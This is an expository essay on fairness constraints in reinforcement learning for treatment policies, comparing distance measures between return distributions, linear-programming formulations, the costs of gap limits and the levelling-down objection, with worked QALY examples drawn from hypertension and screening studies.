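$$d(i,j) = \max_a \Big( |R(i,a) - R(j,a)| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P_a(i),\,P_a(j)\big) \Big).$$

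Here R(i,a) is this year's reward under treatment a, and P_a(i) gives the probabilities of next year's states. W₁ is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one patient's distribution over next year's states into the other's. The formula defines d in terms of itself, but a computer can start with d = 0 everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

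Take two patients whose health never changes, whatever the treatment, with yearly rewards of 0.99 and 0.97. At γ = 0.97 the formula gives d = 0.02 + 0.97d, so d is about 0.67. The difference in their returns is also 0.67 QALYs. In general, the metric is an upper bound on the difference between the best returns the two patients could achieve:

$$|V^*(i) - V^*(j)| \le d(i,j).$$

The bound can be loose because the metric adds up yearly differences even when they would cancel in the returns. If the two patients swapped rewards every year, d would still be 0.67, but their returns would differ by only about 0.01.

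This inequality helps determine whether a gap is avoidable. Suppose that patient i can expect two QALYs more than patient j under some policy, but d(i,j) is only 0.3. Patient i's best possible return is at least what i gets now, and j's best is at most 0.3 below i's best. Patient j must therefore be at least 1.7 QALYs short of what the right treatment could achieve. A constraint could allow each pair a gap of ε + d(i,j). Giving every patient the best available treatment would always satisfy this limit, but might violate a limit of ε alone.

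Knowing d is difficult. In a simulation, the modeller has every patient's probabilities under every treatment, but real records show what happened under only one treatment at a time. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. For example, 4,590 survey records make more than ten million pairs, even before accounting for how each patient's state might change.

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* instead uses the metric to bring demographic groups closer together. It computes the metric under the policy in use rather than taking the maximum over all treatments, and the result bounds the difference in return between two people from different groups under that policy. The training method reduces the metric by adjusting rewards and observations, then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the altered problem. In lending, for example, a bank might override an applicant's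 credit score. The experiments cover lending and college admissions, but not medicine.

The method matches people by their position within their own group, because the groups may hardly overlap. Applied to patients, this would compare the sickest quarter of Black men with the sickest quarter of white women, even if the Black men were much sicker. The comparison would then include differences in how sick the patients are, which clustering by risk leaves out.

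### Whose benefit the return counts

So far the return has measured the patient's health. In many uses of reinforcement learning it measures what the decision-maker wants, and Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, argue that a fairness constraint can then equalise the wrong quantity. When a borrower defaults, for example, the lender and the borrower lose different amounts, and in sentencing the judge and the defendant may want opposite results. Equal returns for the decision-maker across groups therefore don't show that the groups themselves fare equally well.

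The same could happen if a hospital subtracts its costs from the reward. Suppose patient A can expect 8 QALYs from treatment, at a cost to the hospital equivalent to 2 QALYs, and patient B can expect 7 at a cost equivalent to 1. The net return is 6 for each, so the hospital would find no gap, although B can expect a year less of healthy life. The hypertension models avoid this because their reward leaves out the hospital's costs. A hospital that wants to include costs can keep them in the objective and apply the constraint to QALYs alone.

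Measuring the right benefit doesn't prevent levelling down. Blandin and Kash simulated a lender who makes two rounds of loans to applicants from two groups. In one scenario, repaying a loan used up the disadvantaged borrowers' savings and always lowered their credit scores, so the lender profited from loans that harmed them. An existing method required qualified applicants from the two groups to have average credit scores within 0.05 of each other. It left both groups worse off than a lender who cared only about profit would have, partly by making bad decisions for the advantaged group. Overall equality didn't improve either, because the constraint didn't cover unqualified applicants.

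Blandin and Kash's remedy is to reward three things at once: the decision-maker's utility, the groups' total benefit, and a smaller gap between the groups. If the last two have equal weight, they prove that the best policy never leaves the disadvantaged group worse off than the profit-maximising policy would. The reason is a simple identity. For two groups with benefits Y₀ and Y₁,

$$Y_0 + Y_1 - |Y_0 - Y_1| = 2\min(Y_0, Y_1).$$

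With benefits of 6 and 9, for example, the left side is 15 − 3 = 12. Lowering the 9 to 6 closes the gap but leaves the left side at 12. Raising the 6 to 7 increases it to 14.

The identity also helps in choosing the penalty weight, λ. For two patients, the average return minus λ times the gap equals the worse-off patient's return when λ = 0.5. Above 0.5, the score rises when the better-off patient's return falls, even if the other patient's return stays the same. The proof of no harm applies to two groups and an exactly optimal policy, though Blandin and Kash argue that the guarantee weakens only gradually for approximate solutions.

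### Distances between uncertain futures

The most direct measure of the difference between patients i and j is the gap in their mean returns, |E[Z_i] − E[Z_j]|, where Z_i is patient i's uncertain return. Methods that learn whole return distributions can compare more than the means, but they need a way to measure the distance between two distributions.

Several of these distances use the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability that the patient's return is at most x. Its inverse, the quantile function F⁻¹(u), gives the return corresponding to a chosen probability u. For example, the patient has a 10% chance of a return of at most F⁻¹(0.1).

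The 2-Wasserstein distance compares the two patients at equal luck, one's worst tenth with the other's worst tenth, and so on up:

$$W_2(Z_i,Z_j) = \left(\int_0^1 \big|F_i^{-1}(u) - F_j^{-1}(u)\big|^2\,du\right)^{1/2}.$$

The Cramér distance compares the probabilities of falling below each level of return:

$$\ell_2(Z_i,Z_j) = \left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F_i(x) - F_j(x)\big)^2\,dx\right)^{1/2}.$$

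Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, call the square of this quantity the Cramér distance. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, take the square root, as here. If returns are in QALYs, W₂ is also in QALYs, but the Cramér distance is in square roots of QALYs.

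The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities p and q that the two distributions give to the same outcome, and ignores how far apart different outcomes are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is infinite if P allows an outcome that Q rules out, and its value can depend on the order. Between a certain 10 QALYs and an even chance of 10 or 18, it is ln 2 one way round and infinite the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence repairs both faults by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

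$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

Chen and Marrero (2025) penalised cross-entropy, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus the first distribution's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Cross-entropy is therefore above zero even when two uncertain distributions are identical.

Suppose one patient is certain to get 10 QALYs and another is certain to get 18. Their outcomes differ by 8 at every quantile, so the Wasserstein distance is 8. The cumulative functions differ by 1 from 10 to 18 and agree elsewhere, so the Cramér distance is √8, or about 2.83. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, because the average distribution gives each outcome a probability of one half, which makes each of the two terms ½ ln 2.

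If the second patient's return fell to 11, the Wasserstein and Cramér distances would both fall to 1, while the other two would not change. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) shows the same behaviour in an example from *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on image-generating networks, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at ln 2 until the distributions coincide, then drops to zero. A learning algorithm improves by following small changes in its score, so if the measure stays constant, the algorithm can't tell which changes help. The problem is milder when the distributions overlap slightly. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that the divergence levels off as the overlap disappears.

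Chen and Marrero use the case of 10 and 18 QALYs to explain why the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon penalties did badly in their experiments. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't separate it from other possible causes. Even at λ = 0, where the penalty has no effect on the loss, the best-off low-risk patient got over three QALYs less in those runs than in the ordinary unconstrained run, so something besides the penalty must have differed.

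Distances between return distributions can also be positive when the means are equal. Suppose one patient is certain to get 10 QALYs and another has an even chance of 5 or 15. Both have an expected return of 10, so the return gap is zero. The second patient's outcome is always 5 QALYs away from the first's, so the Wasserstein distance is 5. The cumulative distribution functions differ by one half from 5 to 15, so the Cramér distance is √(10 × 0.25), or about 1.58.

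A limit on the Wasserstein distance could therefore reject a policy that gives two patients equal expected returns. That may be desirable if the policy exposes one of them to unnecessary risk. But if one patient's disease is less predictable, there may be no treatment that removes the difference, and the policy could meet the limit only by making the other patient's outcome less certain.

### What a small distance guarantees

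A tolerance on any of these distances is useful for limiting return gaps only if it also limits the gap in means. For the Wasserstein distance, this follows from the fact that the expected return is the average of the quantile function:

$$|E[Z_i]-E[Z_j]| = \left|\int_0^1 \big(F_i^{-1}-F_j^{-1}\big)du\right| \le \int_0^1 \big|F_i^{-1}-F_j^{-1}\big|\,du \le W_2(Z_i,Z_j).$$

The last step holds because the square root of an average square is never smaller than the average. So if the Wasserstein distance between two returns is 0.5, their expected values differ by at most half a QALY.

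For the Cramér distance, suppose that all returns lie between a and b. The expected return is then b minus the area under F, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|E[Z_i]-E[Z_j]| = \left|\int_a^b (F_i-F_j)\,dx\right| \le \sqrt{b-a}\;\ell_2(Z_i,Z_j).$$

This guarantee weakens as the range of possible returns widens. The other two divergences also imply limits, because they restrict how much probability can differ between the patients, and moving probability changes the mean by at most the full range. The table sets the measures side by side:

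| Measure | 10 against 18 | 10 against 11 | 10 against 5 or 15 | Gap in means is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in means | 8 | 1 | 0 | the measure itself |
| 2-Wasserstein | 8 | 1 | 5 | W₂ |
| Cramér | 2.83 | 1 | 1.58 | √range × ℓ₂ |
| Kullback–Leibler | infinite | infinite | infinite | range × √(KL/2) |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | range × √(2 × JS) |

A tolerance is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which distance it limits. If discounted returns range from 0 to about 33 QALYs, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.5 QALYs would require a Wasserstein tolerance of 0.5, a Cramér tolerance of about 0.087, or a Kullback–Leibler tolerance of about 0.00045.

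### The distance in the boosted method

This matters for Chen and Marrero's 2026 paper, because the formula that it labels as the 2-Wasserstein distance is

$$\left(\sum_{d=1}^{D}\big[F_i(z_d)-F_j(z_d)\big]^2\,\Delta z\right)^{1/2},$$

where z₁ to z_D are evenly spaced possible returns and Δz is the spacing. Between two neighbouring points on this grid, the cumulative functions are flat, so the sum is exactly the integral in the Cramér distance. For 10 against 18 QALYs with a spacing of 1, the functions differ by 1 at eight grid points, and the formula gives √8 rather than 8. As Bellemare and colleagues note, the Wasserstein distances and the family that includes the Cramér distance agree when the exponent is 1, but not when it is 2.

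The paper's proof that its correction step is easy to compute uses yet another version of the measure, with (Δz)² in place of Δz. This version depends on the grid spacing. For 10 against 18, it is 2.83 at a spacing of 1, 2 at 0.5 and 0.89 at 0.1, although the patients' futures haven't changed. The proof still holds, because a constant factor doesn't change the shape of the problem, but the same tolerance is looser on a finer grid.

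The Cramér distance is a reasonable and arguably better choice for this kind of algorithm. Both hypertension studies build on an earlier algorithm, C51, and like it they store return distributions on a fixed grid. When a training update produces a return between two grid points, C51 divides that return's probability between them. On a grid of whole numbers, a return of 10.3 becomes a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of 11, which preserves the mean.

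Rowland and colleagues proved that this step finds the closest distribution on the grid in Cramér distance. When the algorithm evaluates a fixed policy, each complete update also shrinks the Cramér distance between any two sets of estimates to at most √γ times its previous value. They showed that this guarantee doesn't generally hold for the 2-Wasserstein distance when the estimates are restricted to the grid.

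Bellemare and colleagues give another reason to prefer the Cramér distance. An algorithm that minimises the Wasserstein distance to a small random sample can settle on the wrong distribution, while the squared Cramér distance gives sample gradients that are correct on average. This applies less directly to a penalty between two patients, because the network outputs both distributions in full, without sampling.

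The choice of distance affects which harms count most. Suppose one patient is certain of 30 QALYs, a second is certain of 29.7, and a third has a 99% chance of 30 and a 1% chance of dying at once with 0. The second and third can both expect 29.7, so each has a mean 0.3 below the first patient's. The Wasserstein distance from the first patient is 0.3 for the sure loss and 3 for the small chance of death, which is ten times as large. The Cramér distance is 0.55 for the sure loss but only 0.055 for the chance of death. The Wasserstein distance, which Chen and Marrero name, would therefore be more sensitive to high-risk strategies than the Cramér distance, which is the one they print.

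They allow a distance of at most ε = 0.010 between a patient's return distribution and that of the reference patient, the best-off patient in the group. Because this is a Cramér distance and returns range from 0 to 33 QALYs, the limit guarantees only that the two expected returns are within about 0.058 QALYs, or three weeks, of each other. With a Wasserstein distance, the same limit would keep them within 0.01 QALYs, or less than four days.

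The reported outcomes exceed both limits. After training, the best-off and worst-off patients still differ by 0.37 to 0.53 QALYs, depending on the risk group, and even a gap of 0.37 implies a Cramér distance of at least 0.064. The tolerance applies to the network's estimates, one state and treatment at a time, so it is better understood as a setting inside the algorithm than as a limit that patients' outcomes meet. Chen and Marrero warn that limited data and approximation can make these estimates differ from real returns.

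Reading the distance as a Cramér distance resolves an apparent contradiction. Chen and Marrero report that by the end of training, the distance between the two most different patients in each group had fallen below 0.1. If that were a Wasserstein distance, those patients' expected returns could not differ by more than 0.1 QALYs, yet the reported gaps are larger. A Cramér distance of 0.1 allows a gap of up to 0.58 QALYs, slightly more than the largest gap they found.

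## When the constraint can be met and what it must cost

Even if a hospital chooses its groups, measure of benefit and tolerance carefully, there may be no policy that meets the limit. Or the only policies that meet it may give some patients worse care than they could have had. Both problems depend on how well each patient could do under the available treatments, which researchers with a complete model of the disease can calculate before they train a policy.

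### Gaps that no policy can close

Chi and colleagues use a two-state example to prove that some gaps are unavoidable. One group of patients starts in a state that gives the same reward every year, and the other starts in a state that gives none. No treatment changes the rewards or moves anyone between the states. If the yearly reward is 0.3 and γ is 0.97, the first group's return is 0.3/(1 − 0.97) = 10 and the second's is 0. The gap is 10 under every policy, so no policy can meet a tolerance of 9.

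Something similar can happen in medicine. Suppose two people have permanent conditions that no blood-pressure drug affects, and one has a quality of life of 0.9 and the other 0.6. The gap between their total QALYs will grow by 0.3 for every year they both live, whatever their doctors prescribe.

Most gaps have several causes at once. For two groups, 0 and 1, Chi and colleagues prove that

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max_{s,a}|r_0(s,a)-r_1(s,a)| + R\,D_{\text{policy}} + D_{\text{states}}\Big).$$

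The maximum is the largest difference between the groups' yearly rewards for the same state and treatment. D_policy is the average difference between the two policies over the states that one group visits. The difference in each state is the sum of the differences in the probability of each treatment. R is the largest possible yearly reward. D_states is how much the average yearly reward could differ because the groups spend their years in different states. Dividing by 1 − γ turns a yearly difference into a lifetime one.

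No policy can change the reward functions, so equal returns may be impossible if these functions differ greatly. Policies do affect the other two terms, and Chi and colleagues built a training method to reduce one of them, D_states.

The bound can be very loose. If two groups never received the same treatment in the same state, D_policy would be 2. With rewards of up to 1 a year and γ = 0.97, the middle term alone would then allow a gap of 67 QALYs, twice the highest possible return. But in the hypertension model, a treatment changes the current year's reward only through drug burden, which is about 0.01 for five drugs at standard dose. Using this value instead of the crude estimate reduces the middle term to a third of a QALY. If the groups also have the same reward function, any larger gap must come mostly from how often their members fall ill or die.

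For groups with the same rewards and policy, only D_states remains. Chi and colleagues omit the factor 1/(1 − γ) from this special case, apparently by mistake. In the two-state example, D_states can be as low as 0.3, while the gap is 10.

The theorem shows when a gap must be small, but not when it must be large. For that, a modeller needs the range of returns that each patient can attain. Suppose patient i can attain anything from L_i to U_i, and one patient's care doesn't affect another's. The smallest tolerance that any set of policies can meet is then

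$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \max\big(0,\ \max_i L_i - \min_j U_j\big).$$

If one patient gets at least 7 QALYs even without treatment, and another can reach at most 6, no tolerance below 1 is possible.

### Solving the constrained problem exactly

To find these ranges, and the best policy within a tolerance, researchers solve for the probability that a patient is in a given state and receives a given treatment, rather than the probability of prescribing that treatment in that state. These joint probabilities make up the occupancy measure.

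Suppose all patients are healthy in year one, and 60% of them receive a drug. The occupancy measure for that year is 0.6 for "healthy, drug" and 0.4 for "healthy, no drug". If 10% of treated and 20% of untreated patients have a stroke, then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14 of all patients start year two after a stroke, and 0.86 start it healthy. If we count a healthy year as 1 and a year after a stroke as 0.6, and ignore the drug's burden, the expected return over two years is 1 + 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.6 = 1.944.

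The advantage of this description is that the return is a plain weighted sum of the unknowns. A patient's chance of being treated in both years, by contrast, is a product of prescribing probabilities, so the return is not linear in those. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, use the occupancy measure to write the whole constrained problem as a linear programme. With w_i for group i's share of the population, and the patients' own benefit as the objective, it reads

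$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{d\,\ge\,0}\quad & \sum_i w_i J_i, \qquad J_i=\sum_{h,s,a} d_{i,h}(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a d_{i,1}(s,a)=\mu_i(s)\\
& \sum_a d_{i,h}(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P_i(s\mid s',a')\,d_{i,h-1}(s',a') \quad (h\ge 2)\\
& -\varepsilon \le J_i-J_j\le \varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

Here d_{i,h}(s,a) is the occupancy measure for group i in year h, μ_i gives the group's distribution of starting states, and P_i gives its probabilities of moving between states. The two equations require that every patient in a state either started there or came from a state occupied the year before. The last line limits the gap, and it is linear because the difference between two linear sums is also linear. Standard software can solve such a problem exactly. To recover the policy, the modeller divides each d_{i,h}(s,a) by the sum of d_{i,h} over all actions in state s.

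Comparing every pair among 1,000 patients would take 999,000 inequalities. The same limit takes only 2,000 if we add one unknown, m, and require m ≤ J_i ≤ m + ε for each patient. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) uses a similar method for exact equality, setting every group's average benefit equal to one unknown number.

An older linear programme for Markov decision processes treats the state values as unknowns and finds the smallest values that are no lower than any treatment could deliver. Wen and colleagues warn that it may fail once a parity requirement is added. Chi and colleagues add the gap limit to this programme. For example, if two patients can reach at most 10 and 6 and the tolerance is 2, the programme returns values of 10 and 8, which satisfy the limit even though no treatment gives the second patient 8.

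Wen and colleagues also prove that the best policy under a parity constraint may have to be random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Suppose one patient gets 10 QALYs from a good treatment and 7 from none, and their expected outcome must be lowered to 8 to keep the gap with another patient within the limit. The best policy gives the good treatment with a probability of one third, which a doctor would have trouble explaining to the patient.

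They also show that a fair policy always exists if a person's benefit depends only on the decision and not on their state, as when the benefit is getting a loan. Using the same lottery for everyone then gives the groups equal expected benefit. QALYs don't meet this condition, because the same drug helps some patients more than others.

Satija and colleagues don't address whether the limit can be met. They assume that the modeller already has a policy that meets it with a margin, which they call a strong assumption. They suggest starting from any policy the practitioner regards as fair, even a poor one, and setting the tolerance to fit it. In the two-state example, no policy meets the limit if the tolerance is below 10.

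Linear programming requires a known model, and Chi and colleagues point out that it becomes impractical with very many states or treatments. The simulated hypertension patients may be an easier case. If a patient's blood pressure and cholesterol follow a fixed path with age, only the health condition changes at random, and the linear program has just 2,100 unknowns per patient (10 years × 10 conditions × 21 treatments). Researchers could compute each patient's best attainable return and see how much of a gap between patients any policy could remove.

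### The price of a tighter tolerance

In this invented example, two groups of equal size share no resources. With the available treatments, patients in group A can attain between 7 and 10 QALYs, and patients in group B between 4 and 6.

| Tolerance | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Below 1 | no policy | no policy | – |

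Group B stays at 6 QALYs because no treatment can do better for it, so the gap narrows only by giving group A worse care. Between tolerances of 4 and 1, tightening the limit by one QALY lowers the average outcome by 0.5 QALYs, because group A loses one QALY and makes up half of the population.

This rate is the constraint's dual variable, or shadow price. Solvers for linear programmes output one for every constraint, and Chi and colleagues describe theirs as the "per unit cost" of return parity. If the dual variable is 0, the best policy already meets the limit and would be the same without it.

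Each equal step in tightening the tolerance lowers the best achievable average outcome by at least as much as the step before. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each patient is treated under the best policy for a tolerance of 4 or the best for a tolerance of 2. This combined policy meets a tolerance of 3, and its average outcome is halfway between those of the two policies. The best policy for a tolerance of 3 does at least as well, so going from 4 to 3 never lowers the average more than going from 3 to 2. A hospital can therefore tighten the limit in steps and stop when the next step would lower the average too much.

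The trade-off rate also predicts the effect of a penalty on the gap. A penalty weight λ below 0.5 leaves these groups at 10 and 6, and a weight above 0.5 moves them to 7 and 6. A gap of 2 is optimal only when λ is exactly 0.5, where many other solutions are equally good.

In a larger group, one patient who is hard to treat can make the limit very expensive. Everyone else has to stay within ε of the lowest attainable return, so if their returns can be brought down that far, the average loss among N patients is

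$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ U_i-U_{\min}-\varepsilon\big).$$

Suppose 99 patients could reach 19.5 QALYs and one could reach only 17. With a tolerance of 0.5, each of the 99 would have to lose 2 QALYs, for a total of 198, and the remaining patient would gain nothing. Moving that patient to another group would have avoided this loss, so a poor choice of groups can do a lot of harm.

### When nobody can gain

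The earlier point about perfect optimisers doesn't depend on the invented numbers. If a policy can tell patients apart, treating one takes nothing from another, and the objective is the patients' own benefit, then an exact optimum already gives every patient U_i. A limit that rules out this optimum therefore leaves at least one patient below U_i.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, describe a case in diabetes screening where patients don't compete for tests, because the US could afford to screen every adult. They fitted risk models to US survey data on 18,000 adults. Earlier research suggested that screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%, so the best rule is to screen everyone above that threshold. This rule covers 76% of white patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients.

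To screen 85% of each group instead, doctors would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then have a test whose burden outweighs its benefit, and some Asian patients would miss a test they needed. Equalising the share of diabetes cases that screening misses has much the same effect. The best rule misses 1.7% of cases among white patients and under 0.1% among Asian patients. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients bring both shares to 0.7%.

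These constraints apply to decisions and errors rather than to returns, so they are related to a gap limit but not the same. But the loss arises in the same way. Each patient was already getting the best decision for them, and the constraint changed some of those decisions.

### When a limit can help someone

The argument has four conditions, and real health systems often break at least one of them.

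**Patients share a budget.** Suppose a clinic can divide one treatment slot between two patients. The full slot would raise patient A from 7 QALYs to 10, or patient B from 4 to 6. Without a constraint, A gets the whole slot because A gains more from it, and the returns are 10 and 4, an average of 7. If A gets a share x, the gap is (7 + 3x) − (4 + 2(1 − x)) = 1 + 5x. A gap limit of 3 therefore caps x at 0.4. At that share, A gets 8.2 QALYs and B gets 5.2, an average of 6.7.

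B gains 1.2 QALYs here and A loses 1.8. Whether B's gain justifies A's loss is a real ethical question, whereas without shared resources there was a loss and no gain. Tightening the tolerance by one QALY also lowers the average return by less than it did in that case, by 0.1 QALYs.

With a limit of 1, B gets the whole slot, and the returns are 7 for A and 6 for B. The returns were the same under a limit of 1 when the groups shared nothing. With the shared slot, the constraint moves a treatment to someone worse off, but without sharing, it withholds a treatment that nobody else could use. If a hospital publishes only its final returns or only its gap, readers can't tell which of these happened.

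Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a similar trade-off with free rides to court for 10,000 people, half of them Black and half white, on a budget of $10,000. In their fictional city, Black residents live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The programme that gets the most people to court adds 730 appearances and gives about 30% of its rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides lowers the gain to 710 appearances, a loss of less than 3%.

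A shared budget doesn't justify every fairness rule. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves that policies meeting one causal definition, counterfactual equalised odds, are almost always strongly Pareto-dominated, meaning that another policy within the same budget is better by every preference under consideration. Another definition can require a college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of preparation.

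**The policy can't see who the patient is.** Suppose two groups respond differently to two treatments, and the policy doesn't know which group a patient belongs to:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 9 | 6 |
| Group Y | 6 | 8 |

The best blind policy gives everybody treatment 1, for returns of 9 QALYs for group X and 6 for group Y. Under a gap limit of 1, it would give treatment 1 to only 60% of patients, chosen at random, for returns of 7.8 and 6.8. Group Y gains 0.8 QALYs and group X loses 1.2. If the policy could use group membership, it would give each group its better treatment, for returns of 9 and 8. Both groups would do better than under the constrained blind policy, and the gap would still be 1.

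Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find this kind of harm in their diabetes data. A model without race and ethnicity estimates a 1.15% risk of diabetes for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5. That is below the screening threshold, but nearly 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. This model would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who should expect to benefit from it, and would screen about 9% of white patients for whom screening is not worthwhile. There may still be good reasons, as they acknowledge, to keep race out of a medical formula, but doing so harms patients in every group.

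Blindness also makes the constrained problem harder to solve. If doctors may not use some feature y, patients who differ only in y must have the same chance of each treatment. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) includes this condition in its formulation. In the occupancy measure, each chance is a ratio of unknowns. Setting two such ratios equal gives a nonlinear constraint, so an ordinary linear programme no longer works.

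**The objective is something other than the patients' benefit.** A hospital that subtracts its own costs from the reward may give some patients less than the best available care, and a limit on outcome gaps could then lead it to treat them better. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that a limit could also have the opposite effect. Hu and Chen studied a classifier that tries to label people accurately, and counted how many members of each group received the favourable label. Tightening a limit that already constrains the classifier always makes it less accurate. They prove that some amount of further tightening also fails to increase the number of favourable labels in either group, and in some cases reduces it in both.

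In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) study yes-or-no decisions based on a predicted probability, such as the probability that a patient has a disease. They find that the rules with the best trade-off between the decision-maker's goals and fairness between groups always use cut-offs that differ by group. Some of these are upper cut-offs, which select people with a low probability over people with a high one. If a treatment helps patients who have the disease and harms those who don't, a policy could therefore narrow the gap between two groups by treating the wrong people in the better-off one. A within-group constraint would give some protection against this, because it compares those people with others in their own group.

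In Chen and Marrero's simulation, the constraint raised the lowest return in the high-risk group without lowering the highest. This is probably because the algorithm hadn't found the optimum and the constraint helped it train. A better optimiser might have found the same gains without the constraint.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have long debated the levelling-down objection, which holds that equality is not worth having when it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply this objection to algorithms in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that many fairness measures equalise groups by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. In one of their examples, a screening system detects cancer less often in one group than in another, and its designers can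 close the gap by making it miss more cancers in the better-served group.

Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may hold back the better-performing group when ideally it would help the other one, because it enforces fairness only by restricting which policies are allowed. In a toy example, two groups cross a grid to reach a star, and one group moves less predictably and takes longer, so the fair policy sends the faster group by a longer route. Satija and colleagues caution against using the method where this kind of fairness is unsuitable, and medicine seems to be one such setting.

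Their suggested remedy is to change the environment as well as the policy. In the case without shared resources, a new drug that raised group B's best attainable return from 6 to 8 would bring the groups within a tolerance of 2 without lowering group A's return, which retraining alone cannot do.

Some egalitarians accept the loss. Strict egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, so they consider returns of 7 and 6 better in one respect than 10 and 6. A pluralist can agree and still reject the policy, because equality is only one good among several and three QALYs is a lot to give up for it. A practical defence is that a hospital barred from improving group A's care until group B catches up has a strong reason to look for better treatments for group B. But patients in group A would lose years of healthy life while they wait, and the wait may be long.

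Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and don't care about the gap as such. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the returns is one way to express this, and it makes an extra QALY count twice as much for someone with 5 as for someone with 10. In the case without shared resources, the result is a return of 10 for group A and 6 for group B, since giving group A less helps nobody. With one slot to divide, A gets a third of the slot and B gets the rest, for returns of 8 and 5.33.

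*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) avoids levelling down in another way. It limits the choice to Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those where no alternative helps one group without hurting another, and then selects the fairest. Without shared resources, only the policy with outcomes of 10 and 6 qualifies. When the groups share the slot, every way of dividing all of it between them qualifies, so a rule that chooses the smallest gap gives the whole slot to B.

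### Floors under the worst-off

Sufficientarians want everybody to have enough, which suggests a minimum instead of a gap limit. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which would require a system to meet a given standard for every group, such as detecting a certain share of cancers. For treatment policies the equivalent is J_i ≥ q, where q is the lowest acceptable return. This constraint is linear in the occupancy measure, so it is no harder to solve than a gap limit.

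The table compares these rules in the two worked cases. Where a rule allows several policies, the table shows the one with the highest average.

| Rule | No shared resource | One shared slot |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 10 and 6 | 10 and 4 |
| Gap of at most 3 | 9 and 6 | 8.2 and 5.2 |
| Floor of 5 | 10 and 6 | 8.5 and 5 |
| Highest sum of logarithms | 10 and 6 | 8 and 5.33 |
| Smallest gap among Pareto-optimal policies | 10 and 6 | 7 and 6 |

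In the case without shared resources, only the gap limit lowers any patient's outcome. When the patients share a treatment slot, all four alternatives to maximizing the average outcome move treatment to the worse-off patient.

A floor can also be impossible to meet. If the floor q were 7, no treatment would bring group B up to it. This would show that the available treatments aren't good enough for group B, and making group A worse off wouldn't help meet the floor. However, a floor doesn't limit differences between groups that are above it.

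Fang, Wang and Wang, in *Fairness-Oriented Learning for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, maximise the average outcome while keeping a quantile of the outcomes across all patients, such as the tenth percentile, at or above a chosen floor. In their example, each patient has a score X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and treatment changes the expected outcome by 3 − 5X. Treatment helps on average when X is below 0.6, but it also makes outcomes much less predictable.

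| Who receives treatment | Average outcome | Tenth percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.50 | 0.16 |
| X up to 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| X up to 0.5 | 2.37 | 0.20 |
| X up to 0.6 | 2.40 | −0.03 |
| Everybody | 2.00 | −2.29 |

Treating everyone up to 0.6 gives the highest average outcome. Requiring a tenth percentile of at least 0 moves the cut-off to 0.5, which lowers the average by only 0.03 and raises the tenth percentile from −0.03 to 0.20. Fang and colleagues reasonably call this a good trade-off.

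This trade-off concerns risk, however, not differences in expected return. It affects only patients with X between 0.5 and 0.6, who each lose an expected benefit of 0.25 but avoid a treatment that would have roughly tripled the spread of their outcomes. No patient's expected return rises, as the general argument implies. A patient who cares only about the average outcome would prefer to have the treatment, but a cautious one might not.

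Fang and colleagues extend the method to treatment in several stages, as in chronic disease. The computation is harder than for a floor on each expected return, because the quantile condition isn't convex and an algorithm may return a suboptimal solution. A quantile floor also doesn't limit how bad outcomes can get below that quantile, so a policy can meet a floor on the tenth percentile however badly the worst-off tenth of patients do.

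## Adding the gap to the training loss

The linear programme requires every transition probability in advance, and it becomes impractical with very many states. Researchers who instead train a neural network often add the gap to the training loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. Chen and Marrero did this in January 2025 with fair distributional reinforcement learning, a between-group method that adds one term to the loss of an existing algorithm, C51.

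### How C51 learns a return distribution

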